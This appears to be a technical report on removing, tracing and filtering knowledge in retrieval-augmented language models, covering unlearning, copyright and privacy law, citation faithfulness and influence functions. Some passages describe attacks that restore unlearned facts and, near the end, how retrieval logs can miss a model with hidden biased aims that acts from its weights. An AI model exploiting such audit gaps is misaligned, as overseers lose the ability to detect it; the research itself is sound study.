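A database of raw text stores facts within passages, and the same fact often appears in many different documents. After one passage is deleted, a search may still return another that states the same fact. This is likely with MassiveDS, the 1.4-trillion-token database, because its developers removed duplicates from the results of each search and not from the database itself.

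If an operator's search has a 99 percent chance of finding each copy of a fact, independently of the others, the chance of finding all m copies is 0.99^m. That is 95 percent for a fact in five documents. For a fact in 500 documents it is 0.7 percent, and on average five copies remain, any one of which is enough for the model to answer.

Exact copies are the easiest to find, because they share long runs of words. To find paraphrases, the operator has to compare embeddings and choose a distance cutoff, with the same risk of deleting too much or too little. Co-LMLM's database may hold many entries for a well-known date, one for each marked mention. These entries should be easier to gather because their keys are similar, but Feldman and colleagues tested deletion only on TOFU's fictional authors.

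Maini and colleagues divide real-world unlearning into two problems, finding the data to forget and then forgetting it. Their TOFU benchmark tests only the second. They expect requests to come mostly from private individuals who appear in few documents, perhaps in a single Wikipedia article. Deletion is most practical in these cases because an operator could search for the person's name and review each result. That would not be feasible for a president, who appears in too many documents.

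Even after an operator deletes every copy of a fact, a model can sometimes work it out from other text. For example, if the operator deletes every mention of a woman's year of birth, an obituary may still give her age and the year she died.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) offers some evidence that a model can infer a fact without the article that states it. The researchers used a program that compares meanings to find facts that appeared in only one Wikipedia article, then trained a model without those articles. The model still preferred the right answer to wrong ones for some of these facts, which they attribute to knowledge from other articles. Their model answered from its weights, but a model that reads passages from a database could make the same inferences.

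### Models that trained on the deleted text

An ordinary model may still produce a fact after every passage stating it has been deleted from the database. If the model's training data included the same text, the fact may also be in its weights, and the deletion only removes the source a user could have checked. This applies to RETRO, which trained on the same collection that filled its database, and to most models that retrieve in context, since their databases are largely web text and Wikipedia.

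Experiments outside text retrieval show the same pattern. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) tested an image classifier that combined a normally trained network with an editable memory. After the researchers deleted a tenth of the training images from the memory, the classifier still showed substantial traces of having trained on them. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) reports that deleting entries from an AI agent's memory cut the rate at which searches found them from 100 percent to zero, but the agent forgot better when the researchers also updated its weights.

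An operator with an ordinary model therefore has to change both the weights and the database. If the operator changes only the weights, a retrieved passage can supply the answer again. Unlearning in the weights can also affect retrieval. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that it can impair a model's ability to use the forgotten knowledge when a user deliberately puts it in the prompt.

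Facts that a model has unlearned often return. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment from 2024 in which researchers unlearned a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. The model recovered more than 88 percent of what it had supposedly lost. Since the retraining didn't include the tested facts, they must still have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can also bring facts back, so a developer could undo the unlearning by accident.

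Some methods suppress only the wording they were trained on. According to *TULIP* (2026), the forget quality of NPO and a variant called SimNPO drops sharply when the questions are rephrased. The paper's own method, which alters the network's internal values at the layers where the answer becomes readable, held up much better.

Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, can also restore unlearned facts, because rounding may cancel the small changes that unlearning made. TULIP's method withstood rounding to 8 bits but was less effective at 4. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested another recent method at 4 bits. The model's score on questions about news articles it was meant to forget rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, while its score on books it was meant to forget fell by 5.4 points.

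The newest methods do better against some attacks. *RepSelect* (2026) removed hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, and neither quantisation nor retraining on harmless text raised the probability of the removed answers by more than 0.1 points. Retraining on related hazardous text was the most effective attack. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method and a strong competitor both did worse after a single pass of retraining on the removed TOFU answers. That test is harsh, because a model that had never seen the answers would also learn from them. A fairer test would compare how fast the unlearned model and such a model learn the answers.

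### Building removable knowledge into the weights

Ghosal and colleagues designed their natively unlearnable models, or NULLs, to keep each source's contribution separate from the start. In every feed-forward step, all documents share the same 500 neurons. Each Wikipedia article also uses its own selection of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, picked by a random-number generator seeded with the article's title. To remove an article, the operator stops the model from using that selection.

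The network receives no labels showing which facts belong to which article. The shared neurons receive updates from every document, and these updates interfere with one another. An article's own neurons receive updates from far fewer documents, so they learn its particular facts sooner. Little error then remains to change the shared neurons, which mostly retain what many articles have in common.

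The researchers trained a NULL with a billion weights on about 6 million articles. To simulate removing an article, they replaced its neurons with those of the most similar other article. The model then lost most facts that only the removed article contained and kept those that also appeared in other articles, much like a model retrained without it. NPO damaged facts in similar articles about as fast as it removed those in the target article. On four general tests, the NULL averaged 56.0 percent and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 55.5 percent.

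Another experiment used a model trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. After the neurons for the books were switched off, the model resisted prompts designed to extract the text about as well as a model that had never seen the books, and it relearned them no faster than that model learned them. In an ordinary model that had unlearned the books with negative preference optimization (NPO), fewer than ten steps of retraining reversed the unlearning.

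*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole subjects. During training, text labelled as biology updates only a designated set of weights, which developers can remove later. Unlabelled biology text also mainly changed those weights, so the method could tolerate some labelling errors.

NULLs require developers to decide before training what counts as a source. Ghosal and colleagues haven't tested whether the separation survives later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. In their tests, they also specified which article's neurons the model should use, while a deployed system would have to select them automatically.

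Permanent removal is harder than switching an article off. The operator can set the article's neurons to zero, but each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles:

6 million articles × 100 ÷ 8,000 = 75,000

Zeroing one article's neurons removes, on average, 1.25 of the 100 neurons that any other article uses. After 55 removals, half the pool would be gone. Switching the neurons off instead avoids this damage but leaves the knowledge in the weights, where anyone with a copy of the model could switch it back on.

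A NULL can remove an article's exact wording as well as its facts, while LMLM can remove only the facts its annotators marked. But LMLM's operator can read an entry before deleting it and can delete one false date without losing the rest of the article.

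## Keeping copyrighted and private text out of the weights

Deleting text from a database works best when the model never trained on that text. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) built the first full system on this principle in *SILO Language Models*. They trained a model only on text that carries little legal risk, put copyrighted and private text in a database, and let owners withdraw their work by having it deleted there.

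### Training only on permissively licensed text

Min and colleagues collected 228 billion tokens of text that others are allowed to reuse. Some is in the public domain, such as court decisions and old books. Some is code and online discussion under permissive software licences. The rest, including Wikipedia and many scientific papers, has licences that require users to credit the author. It is unclear what crediting an author would mean for a language model, so they left this last group out of their main model.

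That left 99.6 billion tokens, 59 percent of them code and 27 percent legal text. Books made up 3 percent and news 0.2 percent. In the Pile, which includes a lot of copyrighted text, books make up 14 percent and general web pages 25 percent.

Min and colleagues compared the SILO models, which have 1.3 billion weights, with a Pythia model of about the same size that was trained on the Pile with a similar amount of computation. The two performed about equally on the kinds of text SILO had trained on. SILO's perplexity (lower is better) was 5.7 on court opinions and 12.5 on old books, compared with 5.6 and 13.1 for Pythia. On news it was 23.3, nearly twice Pythia's 12.0.

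To explain these gaps, the researchers measured how many short runs of words each kind of test text shared with the most similar part of SILO's training text. The less it shared, the further SILO fell behind Pythia, with a correlation of −0.72. A network trained mostly on code and court opinions has little chance to learn how a product review or an email usually continues. Adding the text that requires credit, which includes Wikipedia, cut perplexity from 20.3 to 11.3 on Wikipedia but only from 23.3 to 21.2 on news. Adding permissively licensed text therefore helps mainly with the subjects it covers, and very little of it is news or recent fiction.

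### How much of the gap the database closes

For each kind of test text, Min and colleagues built a separate database of up to a billion tokens from the same source. They tried two ways of using it: putting a retrieved passage in the prompt, and kNN-LM, which mixes a tally of retrieved tokens into the model's prediction. The table gives the perplexities:

| Test text | SILO, no database | SILO, passage in prompt | SILO, kNN-LM | Pythia, no database |
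|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Medical grant abstracts | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Books, many in copyright | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Enron emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

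With kNN-LM, the database closed 91 percent of the average gap between SILO and Pythia:

(19.0 − 12.0) ÷ (19.0 − 11.3) = 0.91

This figure overstates SILO's performance, because its large wins over Pythia on news, emails and clinical notes offset the gaps that remained elsewhere. If the share of the gap closed were capped at 100 percent for each kind of text, the figure would be about 72 percent. On books, the database closed only 28 percent of the gap. Pythia also had no database in this comparison, and Min and colleagues found that it did better than SILO when given one. Emails and clinical notes contain many stock phrases, so some of the gains there may come from copying.

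The database also helped on ten tests of classifying short texts, such as deciding whether a review is positive. SILO averaged 57.0 percent alone and 71.1 percent with kNN-LM, about the same as Pythia's 70.8 percent without a database.

To see why kNN-LM worked better than passages in the prompt, Min and colleagues replaced one part of SILO at a time with the same part of Pythia. The results improved a lot when they replaced the network that makes the predictions, but changed little when they replaced the network that computes the embeddings for the search. SILO evidently could find similar contexts in unfamiliar kinds of text but could not predict such text well by itself. When a passage is in the prompt, SILO's weak prediction network still has to make the whole prediction, whereas kNN-LM takes part of the prediction straight from the database.

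Perplexity fell steadily as the database grew, and Min and colleagues expected that trillions of tokens might close the remaining gaps. But kNN-LM is impractical at that scale. Putting retrieved passages in the prompt takes much less storage and computation, but it closed only 27 percent of the gap. A larger model trained to follow instructions would probably make better use of the passages, though training it would require far more permissively licensed text than Min and colleagues had.

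### Withdrawing a book

Min and colleagues tested withdrawal with the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured how well SILO predicted each novel with the other six in a database of about a billion tokens of books, and then with no Harry Potter novels in the database. The average perplexities were:

| Setting | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| SILO, no database | 17.4 |
| SILO, database without Harry Potter | 16.5 |
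| SILO, database with the other six novels | 12.9 |
| Pythia, no database | 10.1 |

Removing the other Harry Potter novels undid 3.6 points of the 4.5-point gain from the database. The rest of the gain came from other authors' books, which an owner of the Harry Potter rights couldn't withdraw. The novel being predicted was never in the database, so the experiment shows how much the other books in a series help a model imitate that novel, not whether the model could recite a book stored in the database.

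SILO's model was never trained on the database, but to withdraw a text, the operator must still find every copy, including long quotations in other documents. The training data may also contain some copyrighted or private text. Min and colleagues didn't filter out personal information, and they relied on licence labels, which can be wrong for a particular country. A book may be out of copyright in the United States but still protected elsewhere. A forum post with a permissive licence can also quote a novel that isn't covered by that licence.

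They suggested that owners could allow a system to look up their text but not to train on it. An operator could also pay owners whenever their text contributed to a prediction.

### Removable modules instead of a database

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) makes each data owner's contribution removable without a retrieval database. Each owner trains a separate module of weights on their private text and hands over only the module, so the text never leaves the owner's computers.

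The owners all start from the same public model, which has 7 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. Each owner copies the model's feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, and trains only the copy, called an expert. The frozen original parts keep running beside it. Because every expert learns to work with the same public model, the experts can work together later even though nobody has trained them together.

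Each owner also supplies a router embedding, which starts as the average embedding of sample documents. For each token, the combined model compares its internal list of numbers x with all the router embeddings, picks the four best-matching experts and adds up their outputs:

output = Σ (over the chosen experts i) weightᵢ × Mᵢ(x)

Here Mᵢ is expert i, and a better match gets a larger weight. To withdraw an owner's data, the operator deletes that owner's expert and its router embedding. The other experts need no retraining.

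Shi and colleagues combined the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. The combined model has 37 billion weights, with 20 billion active for each token. It averaged 52.4 across a broad set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. The seven datasets were stand-ins assembled from available text, so the experiment didn't involve actual owners with private data.

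SILO's operator can delete a single document, while FlexOlmo's can only remove everything an owner contributed. An owner who wanted to withdraw one article would have to retrain their expert. FlexOlmo needs no search and no copy of the text, which may matter to a hospital that can't share its records. But its experts are weights and can memorise text.

To measure this, Shi and colleagues tried to recover 10,000 of the mathematics documents from the model. They recovered 0.7 percent when FlexOlmo included the mathematics expert, and 1.6 percent from a separate model trained on the same documents. They also recovered 0.1 percent from a model that had not been trained on the documents, because some text is predictable enough to reproduce without training on it. They recommend stronger protection for owners with sensitive data.

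### Copying and leaking from the database

A model can still copy text from its database even if that text is kept out of the weights, as RETRO's developers warned. A database stores all of its text word for word, while weights retain only a small part of their training text that way. Min and colleagues acknowledge that SILO doesn't prevent such copying.

*RAG-CT* (2026) tested retrieval systems for health care and personal assistance against users trying to obtain other people's data, and found high levels of leakage when the systems had no protection. Rewriting the question or summarising the retrieved text reduced leakage only marginally. This is unsurprising, since a good summary of a patient's record still includes the patient's identity and condition. The paper proposes scanning the prompts instead.

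Another defence, *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025), adds random noise to the scores from which the model chooses each token, with more noise when the risk of a leak is higher. This substantially reduced the extraction of private data and preserved the quality of the answers, although the tests covered few models and datasets. The method's formal privacy guarantee applies to only some of the tokens.

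The guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the output. In its basic form, for every possible answer,

p(answer | record in the database) ≤ e^ε × p(answer | record removed)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose a doctor asks about a patient's diagnosis, and without the patient's record the model would give the right answer with probability 0.001. With ε = 1, the record can raise this to at most 0.0027, which is too low to help the doctor. To reach 0.9, e^ε must be at least 900, so ε must be at least 6.8, which gives weak protection.

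This conflict is much milder in training, where a model can learn general patterns from many records without depending heavily on any one. The RETRO paper therefore suggests training the weights with differential privacy and keeping personal data in the database. The operator then has to control who can search which records. For example, a doctor's question could search only that doctor's patients, so other patients' records never reach the model. This protects records from people who shouldn't see them, but it doesn't address copyrighted text that every user can search.

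### Copyright in weights and in databases

SILO's design assumes that copyrighted text carries less legal risk in a database than in the weights. The US fair use rule allows some copying without permission, depending on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Min and colleagues argued that crediting sources and letting owners opt out would strengthen a fair use defence. But the US Copyright Office and an adviser to the European Union's highest court have since treated retrieval less favourably than training.

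The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training Report*, released in May 2025, says that a model's weights can themselves be a copy of a work. The Office reasoned that if a model can produce a work almost word for word, and the user hasn't supplied the text, the work must exist in the weights in some form. AI companies had told the Office that weights contain only statistical relationships, but it compared them to a JPEG file, which also stores a picture as numbers. In its view, copying the weights can infringe a work's copyright only if the model has memorised a substantial part of that work.

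US courts had reached different conclusions about such claims. In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge called the idea that the Llama models were infringing adaptations of the authors' books "nonsensical", but the authors hadn't alleged that the models could reproduce their books. In Andersen v. Stability AI, another judge let a claim proceed because the artists had alleged that an image model still contained protected parts of their work. The Office agreed that this difference in the allegations mattered.

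Legal scholars also disagree about how easy it must be to extract text from a model for the model to count as a copy of it. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that a model is a copy of any text that someone could reconstruct from it nearly exactly and in substantial part, by any means. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) expects US courts to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward, a result it considers unsatisfying as policy. More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending, and Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases.

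On any of these tests, SILO's weights are unlikely to be a copy of a novel that was not in the training data, but its database plainly is one if it stores the novel's text. The Copyright Office concluded that retrieval reproduces works both when a developer stores them in a database and when a system fetches them from a website to answer a question.

The Office also thought retrieval had a weaker claim to fair use than training. Training on a large and varied collection will often be "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose, which favours fair use. Retrieval picks out particular works because they are relevant to the user's question. The Office considered this less likely to be transformative when the system summarises or abridges works such as news articles than when it links to them. Moving a newspaper's articles from the training data to a database could therefore weaken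 a developer's defence, even though it makes the articles easier to remove.

The report isn't binding law. According to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, the Copyright Office published this unfinished version less than 24 hours before its head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed, and the report's weight in court is unclear.

Parties to current lawsuits are arguing over the same distinction. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, submitted a brief in the case against OpenAI that supports treating training as fair use, but not ChatGPT's web retrieval. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the foundation wants chatbots that fetch pages to obey the pages' licences. As of early November 2026, the judge had not yet accepted the brief. An appeals court's ruling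 against a legal research startup over Westlaw content may also affect these cases. The court stressed that it wasn't deciding a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases soon.

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice concerns retrieval. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over answers from the Gemini chatbot that were based on the publisher's news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges, who had only begun to deliberate by then, don't have to follow it.

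Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court not to rule on training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles. He added that EU law generally permits training on works the developer can lawfully access, under an exception for text and data mining, but cautioned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional.

Retrieval may infringe publishers' rights. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on the opinion, lists two considerations. The first is whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall. The second is whether the answer reports only the facts, which nobody owns, or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. A database of extracted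 facts, like LMLM's, might therefore be safer than one that stores whole articles, though the opinion doesn't address such a design.

Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such use is inherent in the provider's business model or if the provider hasn't taken credible and effective measures against it. By contrast, the American search company Perplexity, which CNN has sued, argues that it can't be liable for automated answers to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

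In a critique of the opinion, *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, which no competition authority has found to be true.

### Erasure under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask organisations to show them their personal data, correct it and, in many circumstances, erase it. Min and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people still debated how the regulation applies to training language models, and that complying could require retraining the model after every erasure. A database makes these requests easier to meet, because its operator can find a person's record, show it to them, and change or delete it.

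Being able to delete a record doesn't make it lawful to have collected or used it. The Copyright Office points out that discarding training data afterwards doesn't change whether copying it was an infringement, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a database. Min and colleagues accept that SILO's operator may still need permission to store copyrighted text.

Deleting the entry may also leave copies elsewhere in the system. The Copyright Office notes that many chatbots keep a history of each conversation, which can include the text they retrieved. An operator who erases a patient's record from the database would also have to remove it from those histories and any backups.

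## Tracing an answer back to its sources

Stored copies of retrieved text make erasure harder, but they also let auditors read what a retrieval system fetched for an answer. An ordinary model leaves no record of where its facts came from.

### What an auditor can read

RETRO searches its database once for every 64-token chunk, so an auditor can set the retrieved text beside the text the model wrote next. Borgeaud and colleagues printed several samples this way and coloured each generated token by how many consecutive tokens matched the retrieved text.

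In the *Hamlet* sample, RETRO had to continue the play's opening lines. The search returned two copies of the scene, and the model continued with Shakespeare's next line, "Long live the king!" After the next chunk, one of the retrieved texts broke off at "I am sick at heart" and ran into the prologue of *Romeo and Juliet*, apparently because the source file held more than one play. The other continued with *Hamlet*, and so did RETRO. With retrieval off, RETRO made up its own dialogue, which is good evidence that it followed the play because of the retrieved text.

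When a system puts retrieved passages in the prompt, the prompt records which passages the model received. It doesn't show which passage contributed to which sentence of the answer, because every layer of the network can combine them all. Many systems therefore have the model add citations, but it generates these the same way it generates any other text, by predicting likely tokens.

Co-LMLM, the model trained to look up marked facts, leaves the most precise record, because each lookup points to a single database entry and the document it came from. But an auditor can't read its queries, unlike the original LMLM's, which were written in text. Neither model leaves a record when it states a fact without looking it up.

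### A correct citation for a remembered answer

A log can prove that the system retrieved a passage, and reading the passage shows whether it supports the answer, but neither establishes that the passage caused the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the passage and the passage both supports the answer and caused it.

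In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves a passage that says "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model answers "Berlin" and cites the passage. It may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and then cited a passage that agreed, which they call post-rationalisation. The output is identical in both cases. Some systems post-rationalise by design, writing the answer first and then searching for supporting documents. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the faithfulness of citations as a critical assumption that remains unverified.

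A user who only wants to know the capital can rely on the passage whether or not it caused the answer. The cause matters more to an operator who has to correct a mistake, because editing the passage won't change an answer that comes from the weights. It also matters when sources disagree, because a model that searches for a passage to match its answer may skip passages that contradict it.

### Changing the passage and running the model again

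The simplest way to test whether an answer depended on a retrieved passage is to remove the passage and ask again. If the answer changes, the original answer depended on the passage. If it stays the same, the result is ambiguous, as in the deletion audit of LMLM, because the model's weights or another passage may have supplied the answer the second time.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on the retrieved passages by changing them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, often a year, everywhere it appeared in the passages. Suppose the passages say that a bridge opened in 1932, and the model answers 1932. The researchers change the year to 1957 and ask again. They conclude that the model relies on the passages if it now answers 1957, and that the answer comes from its weights if it still answers 1932.

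They put 800 questions to each of six open models, with five passages per question, and could classify between 417 and 498 answers per model:

| Model | Weights (billion) | Answers from the weights (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.0 | 15.7 |

Most answers followed the edited passages, but the share that didn't depends on how the researchers made the edits. For the largest Qwen model, it was 8.5 percent when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 17.6 percent when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model may reject an absurd date even if it took its original answer from the passage. An earlier version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still see the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this roughly halved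 the measured rates.

An answer may also have no single cause. The 7.6-billion-weight Qwen model could answer 220 of the questions without any passages, yet for 191 of these it gave the edited passage's answer. Before the edit, its weights and the passage had supplied the same answer.

The four largest models added citations to between 89 and 100 percent of the answers they recalled from their weights, about as often as to their other answers. A common automatic check, in which a separate model judges whether a passage supports the claim, did no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models citing passages that agree with the recalled answer, but the checker must also have missed plain contradictions, because the researchers' edits had removed the recalled number from every passage.

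A better signal was how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the disputed number. But this mainly shows whether the model could have given the answer without the passages, rather than whether it answered from memory. Even when the signal was most precise, more than half of the claims it flagged as not coming from the passages had come from them.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citation switches from one passage to another. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model five passages and had it cite one after each sentence of its answer. They then copied four consecutive words from the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited and ran the model again.

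When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about the actor. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article on Ledger was still in its prompt.

The citation changed for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on web pages. These results show that a few matching words can determine a citation. The model could have read Ledger's name in the right article both times, so the answers didn't necessarily come from its weights.

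Wallat and colleagues reported that up to 57 percent of citations were post-rationalised in a similar test of a larger model, but they counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan found that the words chosen for planting appeared in 60 to 74 percent of answers even when nobody had planted them, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. On Natural Questions, the agents' citations moved for 12.8 to 14.7 percent of claims, about as often as the original model's. The experiment could have missed a difference of less than about seven percentage points.

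### Matching answers to the training text

A model without retrieval keeps no log, but anyone who has its training data can search it for the model's words. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes how to do this across trillions of tokens. A program sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that start there, and stores the sorted list of positions, called a suffix array. In "beavers build dams and beavers build lodges", the two positions where "beavers build" begins are next to each other in the list. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

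The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 10 TB for a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens. Counting how often a phrase occurs in that dataset takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 46 TB of text, mostly from the web, with a compressed index less than half that size. Searches are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds to count a short phrase and up to 25 seconds for a string of 1,000 characters.

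*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built on infini-gram for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens for the longest word-for-word matches with an answer. To select the most distinctive matches, it multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products, which favors long runs and unusual words. Answers in the tests averaged 458 tokens, and for an answer of that length the tool would keep 23 matches before merging any that overlap. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, and the whole process takes about 4.5 seconds.

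When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words in its training data. The user could open the original web page and judge whether to trust it. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer or evidence for it. The same words could appear on a page whose writer goes on to deny them, and the model may have learned the fact from documents with different wording.

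Exact matching also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers, such as variable names. Each new name breaks a match into shorter pieces that many other documents share, so the tool often failed to rank the true source first for excerpts of more than 15 tokens.

### Estimating the influence of training examples

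Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how a model's loss on an answer would change if developers left one example out of the training data and trained the model again. Retraining a large model for every example is impossible, so the estimate relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how the loss changes when each weight increases slightly. For a training example z and an answer q, the influence is

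influence(z, q) = g(q) · H⁻¹g(z)

where g(q) and g(z) are their gradients, and H⁻¹ corrects for how the gradients themselves change as the weights move.

Without this correction, the score is an inner product, like the one used to compare embeddings. Suppose a model had only two weights and the answer's gradient was (0.6, 0.8). A training example with the gradient (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96, so training on it would make the answer more likely. An example with the gradient (0.8, −0.6) would score 0, so training on it would have almost no effect on the answer.

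In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied a version of this method to a model with 8 billion weights and all 160 billion tokens of its training text. They compressed each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers, but the index of 365 million passages took up 87 TB. An index of the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would need about 750 TB at the same size per entry. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for trillion-token training sets.

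Chang and colleagues compared influence scores with BM25, the word-matching method, on about 5,400 facts. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, with at least one in its top ten results for 84.5 percent of the facts, compared with 51.5 percent for influence scores. They then trained the model for one more step on each passage. The passages with the highest influence scores raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for those found by BM25.

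The text that most affects an answer often doesn't contain that answer. In one example, a model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about another man, a professor called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the name. An influence score can reveal a guess like this, which a search for the fact itself would miss.

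Influence scores are still rough estimates. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked them in *Under the Influence* by training small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as sentences naming both Paris and France. They examined only facts that a model learned with those sentences but not without them. Even for these facts, at most 35 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences in one collection of text, and 26 percent in Wikipedia, named both parts of the fact. With one method, 66 percent of the top Wikipedia sentences named only one part.

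Some of those sentences may have had a real influence, because a model trained on many sentences containing "Paris" becomes more likely to write it. But an auditor looking for the source of a fact would mostly find text that doesn't state it. The largest model in this experiment was trained on only 5.6 billion tokens, so the results may differ for larger ones. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training examples.

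### What a retrieval log leaves out

Feldman and colleagues argue that moving knowledge out of the weights makes models more transparent and easier to monitor and audit, provided people can follow how the model uses that knowledge. Borgeaud and colleagues claimed only that seeing the retrieved neighbours gives more insight into a model's output. Both claims are reasonable for facts. If Co-LMLM retrieves a wrong date, for example, the log shows which entry and document need correcting.

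Wallat and colleagues are more cautious, warning that unfaithful citations can lead people to trust answers they shouldn't, especially in law and medicine, where the sources are hard to check. Abbas and colleagues' measurements support a middle position, since passages determined most answers but readers couldn't tell from the citations which answers were exceptions.

Even a perfect log of the facts a model retrieves would cover only part of what the model does. For example, the skills that Co-LMLM uses on tests of common sense and elementary science are in its weights and leave no entries in the log. Feldman and colleagues did not test Co-LMLM's aims.

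Suppose a user asks two assistants which of two medicines is safer, and both retrieve the same ten trial reports. One assistant assesses the reports fairly, while the other favours a particular manufacturer. Their retrieval logs would be identical. An auditor might notice the bias by comparing the answers with the reports, but its cause would be in the second model's weights.

An agent's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it used its sources to reach an answer. Khan and Bhuyan cite an earlier study of two of their search agents, in which the reasoning didn't always match the agents' searches, retrieved text or answers.

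A retrieval log can still provide some evidence about a model's aims. If an assistant helping with a tax return looks up the home address of the user's employer, an auditor has good reason to investigate. A log with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the model can act on information stored in its weights without looking it up.

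## Filtering dangerous content from the weights and from the database

A retrieval log can show that a model looked up something dangerous, but only afterwards. Developers use filters to keep a model from learning, finding or giving out such information. Most work on filtering concerns dual-use knowledge, which can be used for both good and harm. Knowing how to make vaccines, for example, overlaps with knowing how to make biological weapons.

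### Five places for a filter

A retrieval system handles text at five points where someone could filter it. Who that is depends on whether a company hosts the model or has published its weights:

| Filter point | What a filter does there | Who controls it when the model is hosted | Who controls it when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes documents before the model learns from them | Developer | Developer |
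| Database | Removes documents or limits who can search them | Operator | Anyone running a copy |
| Query | Blocks harmful requests | Operator | Anyone running a copy |
| Retrieved passages | Withholds harmful passages from the model | Operator | Anyone running a copy |
| Output | Blocks harmful answers | Operator | Anyone running a copy |

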